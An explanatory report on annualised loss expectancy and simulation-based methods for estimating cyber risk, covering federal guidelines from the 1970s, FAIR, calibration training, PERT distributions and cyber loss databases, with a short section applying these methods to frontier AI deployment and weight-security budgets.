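# Annual loss estimates for cyber risk and their use in frontier AI deployment and security budgets

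## Expected annual loss and the decisions it is meant to inform

Annualised loss expectancy (ALE) is the average amount of money an organisation expects to lose per year to a given type of harmful event. Security staff use it mostly for cyber risk, which covers stolen data, halted operations, fraud, repair costs and other losses that follow when computer systems fail or are attacked. Because ALE is measured in dollars per year, as budgets are, managers can use it to compare risks as different as a server-room fire and payroll fraud, and to decide how much to spend on reducing them. By this reasoning, a safeguard is worth buying if it costs less per year than the expected loss it removes.

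Expected annual loss is the cost of one incident (single loss expectancy) multiplied by the number of incidents expected in a year (annual rate of occurrence).

Single loss expectancy = asset value × share of that value lost in one incident

ALE = single loss expectancy × annual rate of occurrence

Suppose a company has a customer database worth $10 million, an incident typically destroys 25% of that value, and the company expects one incident every five years. The single loss expectancy is $2.5 million and the annual rate is 0.2, so the ALE is $500,000. A safeguard that halved the rate would be worth up to $250,000 a year. The rate is the expected number of incidents per year, not a probability, so it can be far above one. An error that happens five times a day has an annual rate of 1,825. Insurers call the number of loss events in a year frequency and the cost of each event severity. An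 organisation that faces many risks works out an ALE for each and adds them up.

### The federal guidelines of 1974 and 1979

The method is about as old as the large computer centre. An early official version appears in FIPS 31, the US National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for ADP Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974), where "ADP" stands for automatic data processing. Most of the threats in FIPS 31 are physical, such as fire, flood, failed air conditioning and intruders. Its clearest worked example concerns power cuts at a centre that runs three urgent jobs. Staff first estimate what a delay of each length would cost, then how likely a power failure of that length is in a year.

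| Length of delay | Loss | Annual probability | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $3,000 | 0.75 | $2,250 |
| Four hours | $21,000 | 0.31 | $6,510 |
| Eight hours | $67,000 | 0.10 | $6,700 |
| One day | $260,000 | 0.09 | $23,400 |
| Total | | | $38,860 |

About 60% of the total comes from the day-long failure, which would not happen in most years. A computer centre would also have less experience to draw on in estimating this row than any other. If the staff had put the probability at 3% instead of 9%, the total would have dropped to $23,260.

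The bureau was open about how much judgement went into such figures. In a second example, on fraud, the analyst first estimates an expected loss of $155,000 a year across three payment programs, then revises some assumptions that seem improbable and gets $20,000. The bureau argued that "disciplined thinking about risk" justified the effort even when the number stayed rough. That is a fair reason to do the exercise, but a weaker reason to base a budget on the result.

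FIPS 31 also contains the purchasing rule that has accompanied ALE ever since. A safeguard must cost less per year than the amount by which it reduces expected annual loss, and among the combinations that pass, managers should choose the one with the lowest total cost.

Five years later the bureau returned to the subject with a document wholly about estimation, the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), or FIPS 65. Its procedure came from Robert Courtney of IBM, and Reed (1977), in *Automatic Data Processing Risk Assessment*, had already set it out in an interim version for federal agencies. Courtney's idea was to stop asking staff for precise numbers. The team doing the analysis picks the cost of an event from eight values, each ten times the last, running from $10 to $100 million. It picks the frequency from another eight, running from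 once in 300 years to 100 times a day. Each choice has an index from 1 to 8, i for impact and f for frequency, and the expected loss follows from a short formula:

ALE = 10^(f + i − 3) / 3

A million-dollar loss (i = 6) once in three years (f = 3) gives 10^6 / 3, which the bureau's lookup table rounds to $300,000. The database in the earlier example gets the same estimate, because on this scale $2.5 million is nearer to $1 million than to $10 million, and once in five years is nearer to once in three than to once in thirty. The exact product for the database is $500,000. The bureau thought errors of that size harmless at this stage, and held that estimates within a factor of ten were good enough for most purposes. Staff could refine a figure later if the choice of a safeguard depended on it.

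For events that had never happened, the bureau recommended estimating frequency by common sense. Its example was a payment system in which someone could easily change a recipient's address unnoticed and so divert a cheque, and in which between a hundred and a thousand people know this. The fraud must be likelier than once in thirty years and is probably rarer than once in ten days, which leaves once in three years or once in a hundred days. The team should take the lower frequency if one or two hundred people know the trick, and the higher if nearly a thousand know it or if managers tolerate petty dishonesty. This reasoning is sensible, but the ALE can still differ tenfold depending on a guess about how many people know the trick or what managers tolerate.

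The bureau also wanted dollar estimates for losses that have no market price. Reed anticipated the objection that pricing human suffering is callous, and answered that courts routinely do it when they award damages for physical and mental injury.

After the losses were estimated, managers chose safeguards from a grid with threats down the side and protective measures across the top. In the bureau's illustration, measure A costs $10,000 a year and yields a net saving of $24,000, while measure B costs $17,000 and yields $25,000. Because both act on the same threats, adding A to B brings an additional saving of only $6,000. This overlap is easy to miss when each item in a security budget is justified separately.

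The year after FIPS 65 appeared, the US Navy paid for a comparison of five ways to assess computer risk. Morse (1980), in *A Comparison of Risk Assessment Methodologies*, judged FIPS 65 a sound statement of purpose but a poor set of instructions. Morse worked for System Development Corporation, which had built the Navy's own method, and ranked that method first, so the ranking may be biased. The specific criticisms of FIPS 65 can easily be checked against its text, and they are accurate.

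An ALE covers only the events that somebody thought to list, so a threat that the team overlooks counts as zero in the total. FIPS 65 has a long appendix of things that can go wrong, but it gives only a sentence or two on the crucial step of matching each threat to the files and equipment it could damage. The result therefore depends heavily on the team's expertise.

Accuracy was also a concern. For each pairing of a threat with an asset, the team had to estimate the frequency and cost of destruction, alteration, disclosure and loss of service. With 50 files and 10 threats, that could mean 2,000 estimates of frequency and 2,000 of cost. Morse found no specific guidance on how to make them, only advice, encouragement and a few warnings. Morse thought the tenfold scales made sense for a first pass, but they discarded precision where staff had it, as with the price of a replacement disk drive.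 The more an assessment left to discretion, the more the results of two equally expert teams would differ. Morse also wondered whether a risk assessment could justify its own cost, and suspected that an ordinary checklist might be better value.

One of the rival methods in the comparison, from the US Air Force, multiplied an asset's value by the percentage a threat would destroy and by the threat's frequency. This is the formula at the head of this section, and it stayed in use longer than the tenfold scales. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which succeeded the National Bureau of Standards, withdrew the bureau's two guidelines, FIPS 65 in 1995 and the older FIPS 31 in 2005. But NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) still has organisations estimate the likelihood and impact of each cyber risk and enter both in a register. Many analysts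 now simulate a range of possible annual losses instead of calculating only one average.

### What a single average leaves out

Two very different risks can have the same annual loss expectancy (ALE). If one firm loses exactly $1 million every year, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $1 billion and otherwise loses nothing, both have an ALE of $1 million. The first firm can treat the loss as a running cost, like rent. The second will probably never suffer this loss, but if it does, it will go bankrupt unless it can find $1 billion. In *How Much Is Enough?*, an article from the early 2000s on security spending, Soo Hoo wrote that the main drawback of ALE is that it combines frequency and cost into one number, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

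FIPS 31, published by the National Bureau of Standards, includes a table of fire losses. A fire that destroys everything costs $6,685,000 and has an annual probability of 0.0005, so its expected annual loss is $3,342. A smaller fire costs $97,000 and has an annual probability of 0.10, so its expected annual loss is $9,700. A manager who ranked the two by expected annual loss would put the smaller fire first, because its expected loss is almost three times as large.

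The second firm has about a 99% chance of getting through any given decade without a loss, and a manager working from its records would then put its ALE at zero. FIPS 65 would not have helped, because its scales stop at $100 million and once in 300 years, and the firm's risk is a billion-dollar loss once in a thousand years. These problems are minor when losses are frequent and similar in size, but serious when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are common enough to dominate the average.

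Adding up ALEs also hides whether losses are likely to occur together. If ten offices each expect to lose $100,000 a year, their combined expected loss is $1 million, whether their losses are independent or one faulty software update could take down all ten on the same morning. The worst year's losses are larger when the offices can fail together, and the firm's reserves have to cover them.

### Two decisions about frontier AI

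Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies face the same cyber risks as any large technology firm. They also face two decisions that an estimate of annual loss seems, at first, well suited to inform.

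One such decision is whether and how to release a model. A company can let anyone use the model over the internet while keeping it on the company's servers, or limit access to customers it has vetted. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run the model. Or it can hold the model back until the safeguards are better. So far, developers have based this decision more on thresholds of model ability than on sums of money. Applying the bureau's purchasing rule would mean treating delay or restriction as the safeguard and counting the forgone revenue and benefit to users as its cost. Publishing weights fits the annual frame worst, because nobody can recall the copies, so a release this year also adds to the expected loss of later years.

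The other decision is how much to spend on protecting model weights, research code, data centres and customers' data. This is much closer to what FIPS 31 and FIPS 65 were for. A thief who copies the weights gets the product of a very expensive training run and can remove any safeguards the company built in.

Deployment and security decisions differ in who bears the loss. When criminals use a released model to defraud people or break into a hospital's network, the victims bear the loss first. The company loses money only through lawsuits, regulatory penalties or departing customers, though it collects the revenue from the release. A security failure hurts the company more directly, through lost competitive advantage, repair costs and claims from customers, but a stolen model can harm outsiders too. National Bureau of Standards staff made a similar observation in 1974, noting that if someone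 steals market-moving information from a government agency before publication, other traders lose money but the agency has no direct loss.

Suppose a company estimates a 1% chance each year that its model weights will be stolen. The theft would cost the company $200 million and everyone else $2 billion (all figures here are invented). The expected annual loss is then $2 million for the company and $22 million for society as a whole, including the company. Under the rule that a protective measure should cost less than the expected loss it prevents, spending $5 million a year to prevent the theft entirely is easily justified if the company counts society's losses, but not if it counts only its own.

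Liability law is supposed to close that gap. Soo Hoo cites Judge Learned Hand's test from a 1947 towing case, under which someone who causes an injury is negligent if the burden of adequate precautions was less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its gravity. This is the ALE comparison, except that the gravity includes harm to other people. Liability works only where a victim can trace the injury to the company and prove it, which is hard when the immediate culprit is an anonymous fraudster. It is also limited to what the company can pay. A company worth $100 billion that counted only its own losses would record a $200 billion harm and a $2 trillion harm as the same loss in its estimates.

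## Simulating a year of losses step by step

Two firms with the same ALE can have very different annual loss distributions. An annual loss distribution gives the probability of every possible total for one year. Actuaries usually build it from two simpler parts, the number of incidents and the cost of each:

S = X₁ + X₂ + ... + X_N

Here N is the number of incidents in the year, X₁ is the cost of the first, X₂ the cost of the second and so on, and S is the year's total. In a year without incidents, N and S are both zero. Both N and the costs vary at random, whereas an ALE calculation multiplies two fixed averages.

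This is the frequency-severity model. Its basic form assumes that the costs of incidents are independent of one another and of the number of incidents. The average of S is then still the average number of incidents times the average cost, so a simulation also produces the ALE. Real incidents may not be independent. *Modeling and management of cyber risk* (He, Jin and Li, 2024) lists dependence as a third thing actuaries study, alongside frequency and severity.

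### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical company expects 0.2 serious intrusions a year, or one every five years. Analysts often model the number of intrusions in a year with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. At this rate, 82% of years have no intrusions, 16% have one, and just under 2% have two or more.

For the cost, take a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. It needs only a median, here $2 million, and a measure of spread called sigma, here 2. About two-thirds of incidents then cost between $270,000 and $14.8 million. A computer works through these steps:

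1. Draw the number of incidents for one year from the Poisson distribution.
2. For each incident, draw a cost from the lognormal distribution.
3. Add the costs to get the year's total.
4. Repeat for 10,000 simulated years or more.
5. Sort the totals from largest to smallest.

This is Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a distribution by drawing random inputs many times and recording the results. Each of the 10,000 simulated years is one possible version of the coming year.

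The average incident costs much more than the median one. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median times e^(sigma²/2), which here is $2 million × 7.39, or about $14.8 million, and 84% of incidents cost less than that. The ALE is 0.2 × $14.8 million, or about $3 million, although the company loses nothing in most years.

The sorted list gives the rest. In 10,000 simulated years, the 100th largest total is the loss that the company would exceed in about one year in a hundred. Here that is about $54 million, and the 50th largest, the 1-in-200 loss, is about $101 million. Both figures can be checked by hand. Nearly all very bad years contain one huge incident, so the 1-in-100 loss is close to the cost that 5% of incidents exceed, because 0.2 × 5% is 1%. (A full simulation comes out 1% or 2% higher, because a few years have two incidents.)

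These figures are values at risk (VaR), meaning annual losses that a company has only a stated probability of exceeding. VaR is easy to explain to a board, but it does not reflect the size of losses above that threshold. If every incident above $101 million cost ten times as much, the 1-in-200 VaR would not change.

Tail value at risk is the average loss in the years beyond VaR. An analyst calculates it by averaging the 100 largest totals in the sorted list. In the example, this comes to about $190 million, three and a half times the 1-in-100 VaR. The worst 1% of years therefore account for almost two-thirds of the ALE.

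A loss exceedance curve shows all of this on one graph. The horizontal axis shows amounts of money, and the height of the curve at each amount is the probability that a year's loss will exceed it. The table gives some points on the curve before and after the company buys a control that halves the frequency of incidents.

| Annual loss greater than | Probability at 0.2 incidents a year | Probability at 0.1 incidents a year |
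|---|---|---|
| $0 | 18% | 9.5% |
| $1 million | 12% | 6% |
| $10 million | 4% | 2% |
| $54 million | 1% | 0.5% |
| $101 million | 0.5% | 0.25% |

The control roughly halves the height of the curve at every loss size. The old 1-in-100 loss becomes the 1-in-200 loss, and the new 1-in-100 loss is about $26 million. The ALE falls by about $1.5 million, which is the most the company should pay for the control each year under the old federal purchasing rule.

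A different control could leave the frequency of incidents unchanged but cap the cost of each one at $50 million. This lowers the ALE by nearly as much as halving the frequency does, to about $1.6 million. But the average loss in the worst 1% of years falls to a little over $50 million, against about $113 million when the frequency is halved. A company that could survive a $50 million loss but not a $100 million one should prefer the cap, but it couldn't tell this from the two ALEs alone.

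### FAIR and its tree of factors

Estimating the 0.2, the $2 million and the sigma is harder than the arithmetic, because few companies have suffered enough serious intrusions to derive these inputs from their own records. The best-known method for producing them is FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). Jack Jones began it in 2001 while he was head of information security at Nationwide Insurance, according to the FAIR Institute's *Celebrating 25 Years of FAIR*. The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes a version called Open FAIR as two standards.

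FAIR divides risk into frequency and cost, then divides each of those again. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT) Standard* (2021) contains the full tree:

- **Loss event frequency**: how often an attack, error or failure causes a loss.
  - *Threat event frequency*: how often someone or something acts against the asset. It depends on how often they come into contact with it and the probability that they then act.
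  - *Vulnerability*: the probability that such an action succeeds, meaning that the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences.
- **Loss magnitude**: the cost of a loss event.
  - *Primary loss*: the direct cost to the organisation.
  - *Secondary loss*: further costs when customers, regulators or others react. It has its own probability and size.

Suppose that attackers come into contact with the company's network 20 times a year, that they go on to attack in 10% of cases, and that 10% of attacks succeed. Multiplying the three gives the 0.2 incidents a year in the example. The factor that is hardest to pin down is vulnerability. FAIR ranks attackers by percentile, and a defence at the 90th percentile stops all but the most capable 10%. If the attackers are a fair sample of the whole population, one attack in ten gets through. If they all come from the most capable fifth,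 half get through, and the expected frequency jumps from one incident in five years to one a year. So a great deal depends on who the analyst thinks is attacking. (The FAIR Institute now calls this factor "susceptibility", as Tucker explains in *FAIR Standards Update*.)

The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA) Standard* (2021) advises analysts to estimate as high up the tree as good data allow, and to go lower only when that helps. A company with ten years of records on stolen laptops, for example, can estimate the loss frequency directly. If it is choosing between two defences, it may need the lower branches, because each defence acts on a particular branch. A firewall reduces contact with attackers, visible monitoring discourages them from acting, software patches make attacks less likely to succeed, and backups limit the cost.

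A FAIR analysis covers only costs to the organisation that owns the asset, which fall into six types: lost productivity, response, replacement, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage and damaged reputation. When thieves steal card details from a payment processor, the customers' losses count only if the customers sue or the processor pays for their credit monitoring. If an AI developer's stolen model could do $2 billion of harm to other people, a standard FAIR analysis would leave out most of that harm.

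Analysts give a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum for each factor they estimate. The Open Group wants the range to contain the true value 90% of the time, with a 5% chance that the value is below the minimum and a 5% chance that it is above the maximum. Analysts also choose the shape of the distribution. Software then runs the same kind of simulation as in the example.

The Open Group also has two warning labels for misleadingly low estimates. A risk is "fragile" if losses are rare only because a single control holds back frequent attacks, and "unstable" if losses are rare only because nobody has attacked yet. One broken control or one new group of attackers could make the estimate worthless.

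### Probabilities in place of colours

Many security teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, or from low to high, without using dollar figures. They then look up the pair of scores on a risk matrix, a grid of red, amber and green squares. In *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, Hubbard and Seiersen (2023) propose replacing the likelihood score with a probability, the impact score with a range of money, and the grid with a loss exceedance curve. They argue that anyone with the technical skill to work in cybersecurity can do this.

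The book calls current methods "a failure" and says that scores and matrices add noise and error to people's judgement, in a passage quoted by Palo Alto Networks' *The Cybersecurity Canon*. A 2016 review in *Analytics* highlighted a related finding, that many decision-makers choose methods that make them feel more confident without improving their results.

Scores lose information, whether or not one accepts all of this. A loss scored 5 is seldom five times as bad as a loss scored 1, so multiplying scores is meaningless. The Open Group also asks what an analyst should do with a probability of 15% to 35% if one band stops at 20% and the next begins at 21%. Its own example of a colour-style scale also loses information, because any ALE between $1 million and $10 million counts as "high". The company in the worked example would therefore be rated "high" both before and after buying the control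 that halves its losses.

Replacing a colour with a probability helps only if people can estimate probabilities. In their chapter *Calibrated Estimates*, Hubbard and Seiersen say that most people are bad at this, but that training can make most of them very good at it. A person is well calibrated if things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time and their 90% ranges contain the true answer about 90% of the time.

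In the main exercise, the analyst imagines choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the true value falls inside their range, and the other pays $1,000 on nine out of ten spins of a wheel. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it. They repeat this until they have no preference. Trainers also tell people to start with absurdly wide limits, such as 10 to 300 feet for the wingspan of a Boeing 787, and then narrow them.

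There is decent evidence that training changes people's answers. According to a forum post, *How to calibrate your confidence intervals*, Hubbard tested the method on hundreds of people and found that it made 90% of them nearly perfect estimators within half a day. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) summarises independent work, including a forecasting tournament in which one hour of training halved overconfidence and the effect lasted into the following year.

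The most relevant test of calibration training had less favorable results. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after Hubbard's own commercial course, which takes three to four hours. Each time, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger and gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course and improved a lot after it. On the true-or-false questions, they were underconfident before the course and became more so. Analysts whose ranges improved most were no more likely than the others to improve on the true-or-false questions.

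Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly taught people to be less confident, rather than to know when confidence was justified. This is less of a problem for FAIR, because its inputs are ranges and people usually make them too narrow. But the training only partly corrected this, since the study's averages imply that the analysts' 90% ranges still contained the right answer no more than about 76% of the time.

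That gap has a large effect on the ALE when losses are heavy-tailed. In the worked example, 90% of incidents cost between about $75,000 and $54 million. An expert might give that range when it really covers only 76% of incidents. With the same median and a lognormal shape, sigma would then be about 2.8 instead of 2, the mean cost about $100 million instead of $14.8 million, and the ALE about $20 million instead of $3 million. Trained professionals still show this kind of modest overconfidence, which here makes the ALE nearly seven times too small.

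Another difficulty is that someone who estimates the cost of a 1-in-100-year intrusion will probably never learn whether the estimate was right. US weather forecasters got that feedback within hours, and the Behavioural Insights Team reports that their 80% forecasts of rain came true 80% of the time. It contrasts them with nine doctors who were right about pneumonia only 20% of the time when they felt 80% sure.

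### The argument over PERT curves

Many FAIR analyses turn the three estimates into a curve using PERT (program evaluation and review technique), which project managers devised to estimate how long tasks would take. A PERT curve runs from the minimum to the maximum and peaks at the most likely value. Its mean is (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6. Perry and Greig noted in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Subjective Distributions* (1975) that critics already found PERT's formulas inaccurate, and they saw no reason why people's beliefs should follow the particular curve the formulas assume.

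Harner, Beck and Fleisher (2020), of the actuarial consulting firm Milliman, apply the complaint to cyber risk in *Know your cyber blind spots*. They write that PERT is fine for a first look when data are scarce, but that analysts then run thousands of simulations on these rough curves as if they were historical records. Managers who see the result cannot tell how much of it came from guesses. They add that PERT can fail altogether in some situations, citing a warning about ranges whose ends are very large multiples of the most likely value.

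Cyber losses are often like that. In the worked example, a PERT curve would run from $75,000 to $54 million, the limits of the same 90% range. Its most likely value would be at the bottom of that range, because the lognormal distribution peaks even lower, at about $37,000.

| | Lognormal | PERT over the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost of an incident | $2 million | $7 million |
| Mean cost of an incident | $14.8 million | $9 million |
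| ALE | $3 million | $1.8 million |
| 1-in-100 annual loss | $54 million | $26 million |
| 1-in-200 annual loss | $101 million | $31 million |

The PERT curve makes the typical incident costlier. It also makes the worst incidents much milder, because it caps the loss from any single incident at $54 million, even though the expert meant that 5% of incidents would cost more than that.

This is a fault of PERT rather than of FAIR itself. The Open Group lets the analyst choose the distribution and recommends a lognormal one when losses may have a "fat tail". An analyst who follows that advice avoids this error but still has to trust the expert's range.

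Milliman also criticises the assumption that frequency and severity are independent. A state-backed group might launch many small attacks to gather information and lull the defenders, then follow them with one large one. A model that draws frequency and severity separately would not capture this link. The Open Group's partial answer is to analyse attackers of very different ability as separate scenarios, but this doesn't account for a single group that deliberately changes its behaviour.

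Harner and colleagues prefer causal models, in which experts estimate how one event makes another more likely. For phishing, they would ask how staff training, staff turnover and the spam filter each affect the chance that an attack succeeds. These questions are easier to answer than "how likely is a $50 million loss?" Milliman, which sells this kind of work, has since applied it to ransomware, as Beck, Boumezoued and colleagues describe in *Modelling financial losses from a ransomware attack using a causal approach* (2023). But experts still have to supply the probabilities wherever data are missing. A causal model splits the guesswork into more and smaller questions, as FAIR's tree is meant to do, and this probably helps.

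FAIR's defenders mostly reply to the general charge that it is guesswork. The FAIR Institute's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* argues that the method puts analysts' assumptions in writing, so colleagues can challenge them and replace them with better data. *Precise cyber modelling 'a pipe dream', expert says* reports that Jones has told banks to "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy. In FAIR, an estimate is accurate if the true value falls inside its range, however wide the range is. Some supporters accept that the inputs are noisy. Forman's *Deriving Probability Distributions with Pairwise Relative Comparisons*, presented at a FAIR conference, proposes that experts compare possible outcomes two at a time to improve PERT curves.

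Writing a guess down is better than hiding it behind a colour on a risk matrix. That is a good defence of the process, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because a company can document every assumption and still be wrong by a factor of seven.

### What more simulation cannot fix

Sampling error arises because a simulation contains a limited number of random years. If the company simulated 10,000 years of the worked example twice, it would get two different answers. The ALE from a single run would typically miss the true $3 million by about $500,000, and the 1-in-100 loss would typically be off by about $5 million. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of simulated years, so simulating a million years would cut both errors to a tenth. Computing time costs little, so sampling error is not a serious concern.

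Model error comes from wrong inputs or a wrong choice of distribution, and simulating more years does not reduce it. A million simulated years with a PERT curve will put the 1-in-200 loss very precisely at $31 million, even if the right answer is $101 million. *Same Inputs, Different Answers*, from the cyber risk model vendor Kovrr, advises clients whose models disagree to ask which family of distributions each one used, especially if the models agree about typical losses but differ about extreme ones. Switching to a power law, which has an even heavier tail, can change the answer by more than any of the choices above.

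The company would correct errors in its model very slowly if it relied on its own incidents to estimate sigma. At 0.2 incidents a year, it would need 50 years on average to collect ten. An estimate of sigma from ten incidents is typically off by almost 0.5, so the company still could not reliably tell a sigma of 2 from one of 2.5. With a sigma of 2.5, the ALE would be about $9 million and the 1-in-100 loss about $122 million. The company would also have to assume that attackers and software in the fiftieth year resembled those in the first.

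Pooling the experience of many companies would be a quicker way to check estimates against outcomes. Resilience points out in *Frequency modeling alone can't validate a FAIR estimate* that most vendors deliver an assessment, move on to the next client and never learn whether the predicted loss occurred, whereas an insurer does learn this, at least for the losses it covers. Resilience is itself an insurer, so the argument favors its own business, but it is right that FAIR estimates need to be checked against outcomes and seldom are.

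TaoSecurity's *More Thoughts on FAIR* (2007) argued that FAIR without real evidence gave only "a feel-good exercise", but that a risk formula could still show what happens when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. In the worked example, halving the frequency halves the ALE whatever sigma is, but the saving in dollars depends on sigma. It is about $600,000 a year if sigma is 1.5, $1.5 million if sigma is 2, and $4.6 million if sigma is 2.5. A company needs the dollar figure to decide what to pay for the control.

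## What records of cyber losses show

Analysts who pool loss data from many companies draw on commercial databases, insurance claims and public registers of data breaches. Each source misses different losses, and the typical cost of an incident can differ more than tenfold between sources.

### Where the records come from

The largest commercial database is Zywave's Cyber Loss Data, formerly Advisen's, which holds more than 150,000 incidents gathered from breach notices, company filings, court cases and freedom-of-information requests. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) reports a known financial loss for only 5,789 incidents, about one in twenty, in a cleaned version of the Advisen data from 2001 onwards. Nearly half of those were privacy violations, in which a company had itself misused people's information and then faced lawsuits or fines, so they don't belong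 in an estimate of what being hacked costs.

Eling and colleagues also used a database from the software company SAS, which contains more than 35,000 operational losses of every kind, each above $100,000. SAS does not label cyber events, so they searched the descriptions and found 2,123. The $100,000 cut-off has a large effect on the median loss from a malicious cyber event, which is $1.23 million in the SAS data and $150,000 in Advisen's. Their third source was a register of 6,733 US data breaches from 2005 to 2019, kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit. It counts the records exposed but not the money lost.

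In *Cyber risk and cybersecurity* (2022), Cremer, Sheehan and colleagues reviewed 255 articles that use cyber datasets. They note that hacked organisations generally do not publicise the attacks, and that regulators usually do not share compulsory breach reports with researchers.

Insurers have records of what cyber incidents actually cost. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 69,683 US claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025, of which 38,181 had a recorded loss. The claims came from CyberAcuView, a data-sharing organisation founded by large cyber insurers. Verizon calculated each loss as the insurer's costs plus the deductible, which is the part the customer pays. It left out claims on which the insurer paid nothing and set nothing aside, because those losses are known only to be below the deductible. The study also omits uninsured losses and damage to reputation.

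Verizon describes its figures as a floor, which is right for any single incident. But the study leaves out more than 31,000 claims, most of them probably small, and this raises the median. The study may therefore overstate the typical loss and understate large losses.

The broker Willis has a smaller but more international collection of claims. According to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026), it contains 5,500 claims from 95 countries between January 2013 and January 2026, on which insurers paid around $1 billion. That is an average of about $180,000 per claim, not counting anything the customers had to pay.

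### What an ordinary incident costs

The usual benchmark is a 2016 study by Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at RAND, who analysed 12,000 incidents recorded by Advisen. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) reports that a typical breach cost about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. Romanosky included the costs of investigation, customer notification, extra customer support, credit monitoring and legal action.

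The most recent figures from the same database are in the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (IRIS, 2025). They are in 2024 dollars and mostly cover direct costs that had to be disclosed.

| Source | Losses included | Median | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky | Advisen incidents | about $200,000 | not given |
| Eling and colleagues | Advisen, malicious only, since 2001 | $150,000 | 25% above $1.1 million |
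| Eling and colleagues | SAS, malicious only, since 2001, each above $100,000 | $1.23 million | 25% above $4.3 million |
| Cyentia Institute | Zywave incidents, 2015–2024 | $603,000 | 5% above $32 million |
| Verizon | US insurance claims, 2019–2025 | $83,000 | 10% above $920,000, 2.5% above $5 million |

The mean loss in IRIS is $14 million, 23 times the median. An earlier edition had a mean of $19 million, and Claims Journal (2020) reported that 90% of breaches cost less than that. In an interview with NetDiligence, Romanosky called the average "a very misleading figure" because a few breaches at companies such as Target and Sony cost hundreds of millions. The average is a poor guide to what most firms lose, but the ALE depends on it, so an analyst who uses the median instead will get a figure that is much too low.

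Typical losses grow slowly with company size. In IRIS, the median loss is $357,000 for firms with revenue under $100 million and $2.2 million for those with revenue above $10 billion. Large losses grow much faster with size. One incident in twenty costs more than $9.1 million at the smaller firms and more than $266 million at the larger ones.

The most severe losses are much larger relative to revenue in IRIS than in insurance claims. In IRIS, the worst 5% of losses exceed the victim's annual revenue. In Verizon's claims data, the worst 2.5% of claims from businesses with revenue under $25 million start at about 7% of revenue. Policy limits explain little of this gap, since fewer than 1% of claims reached them. A more likely explanation is that small firms' losses become public mainly when they are disastrous. The claims are probably a better guide for small businesses, at least for the kinds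 of losses insurance covers.

The size of a loss depends as much on the kind of incident as on the size of the firm. By 2024 the median ransomware loss in IRIS was $3.2 million, while the median for accidental disclosure and insider misuse was $6,900. A single median for all cyber incidents therefore depends on the proportion of each kind in the database.

Reported losses are much larger for incidents that make the news. For 2024, the Cyentia Institute found a median loss of $28.5 million among incidents picked up by Feedly, a service that tracks media reports, compared with $950,000 in its main database. Estimates that try to include less tangible costs are higher still. eWeek contrasted Romanosky's $200,000 with $150 million from Deloitte, which had tried to price lost customers, stolen intellectual property and damage to the brand. These costs are real, but no one is billed for them, so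 the estimates depend heavily on assumptions.

### How often incidents happen

These databases almost always undercount incidents in recent years because incidents are added late. In the Advisen data, an average of 182 days passed between an incident and the first notice of it, and another 836 days before it entered the database. Eling and colleagues plotted the malicious incidents that the database contained in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021. In each plot, the number of incidents appeared to fall in the most recent period, but the fall disappeared as more entries were added.

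Eling and colleagues used the pattern of past delays to correct for incidents not yet in the database. For example, if 40% of incidents normally reach the database within two years, and it now holds 200 incidents from a month two years ago, the estimate for that month is 500. They first corrected for the delay between notice of an incident and its entry in the database, then for the delay between the incident and notice of it. Their model estimates delays and incident numbers together, because a low count can result from either few incidents or slow reporting.

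After this correction, malicious incidents grew exponentially over two decades, with no clear break in the trend. The SAS data also showed malicious cyber events rising, though less steeply. SAS excludes losses under $100,000, so small incidents cannot account for all of the growth. The rate of growth is less certain than the direction, because part of the measured delay was a backlog that Advisen's staff have since cleared. They entered most of their incidents in a burst, especially between 2016 and 2018.

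A single firm needs to know its own chance of an incident, not the worldwide count. IRIS estimates that a typical firm's chance of at least one significant incident in the next year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. These figures are upper bounds, because the Cyentia Institute divides by the number of organisations already in its incident database, not by all organisations. If nine in ten firms had never appeared there, the 2024 figure for all firms would be about 0.9%. The institute argues that firms likely to have an incident have probably had one before. That may be reasonable for a bank or a hospital, but the method exaggerates the risk for a firm with no recorded incidents.

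Surveys can include attacks that did no harm. In an Israeli government survey from 2020–21, 46% of the 993 firms analysed had dealt with a cyber attack in the previous year, including failed attempts. Only about a tenth of those firms, or 4% to 5% of all the firms, reported any harm. An analyst who multiplied the 46% by an average loss from IRIS would overstate the ALE about tenfold, because almost all of those attacks cost little or nothing.

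### Whether incidents are getting more expensive

Eling and colleagues found no significant change in severity. They compared the whole distribution of losses over time, not just the average, and found that a growing number of small losses had kept it from shifting upwards. They also found no strong evidence that US breach-notification laws had changed which losses became known.

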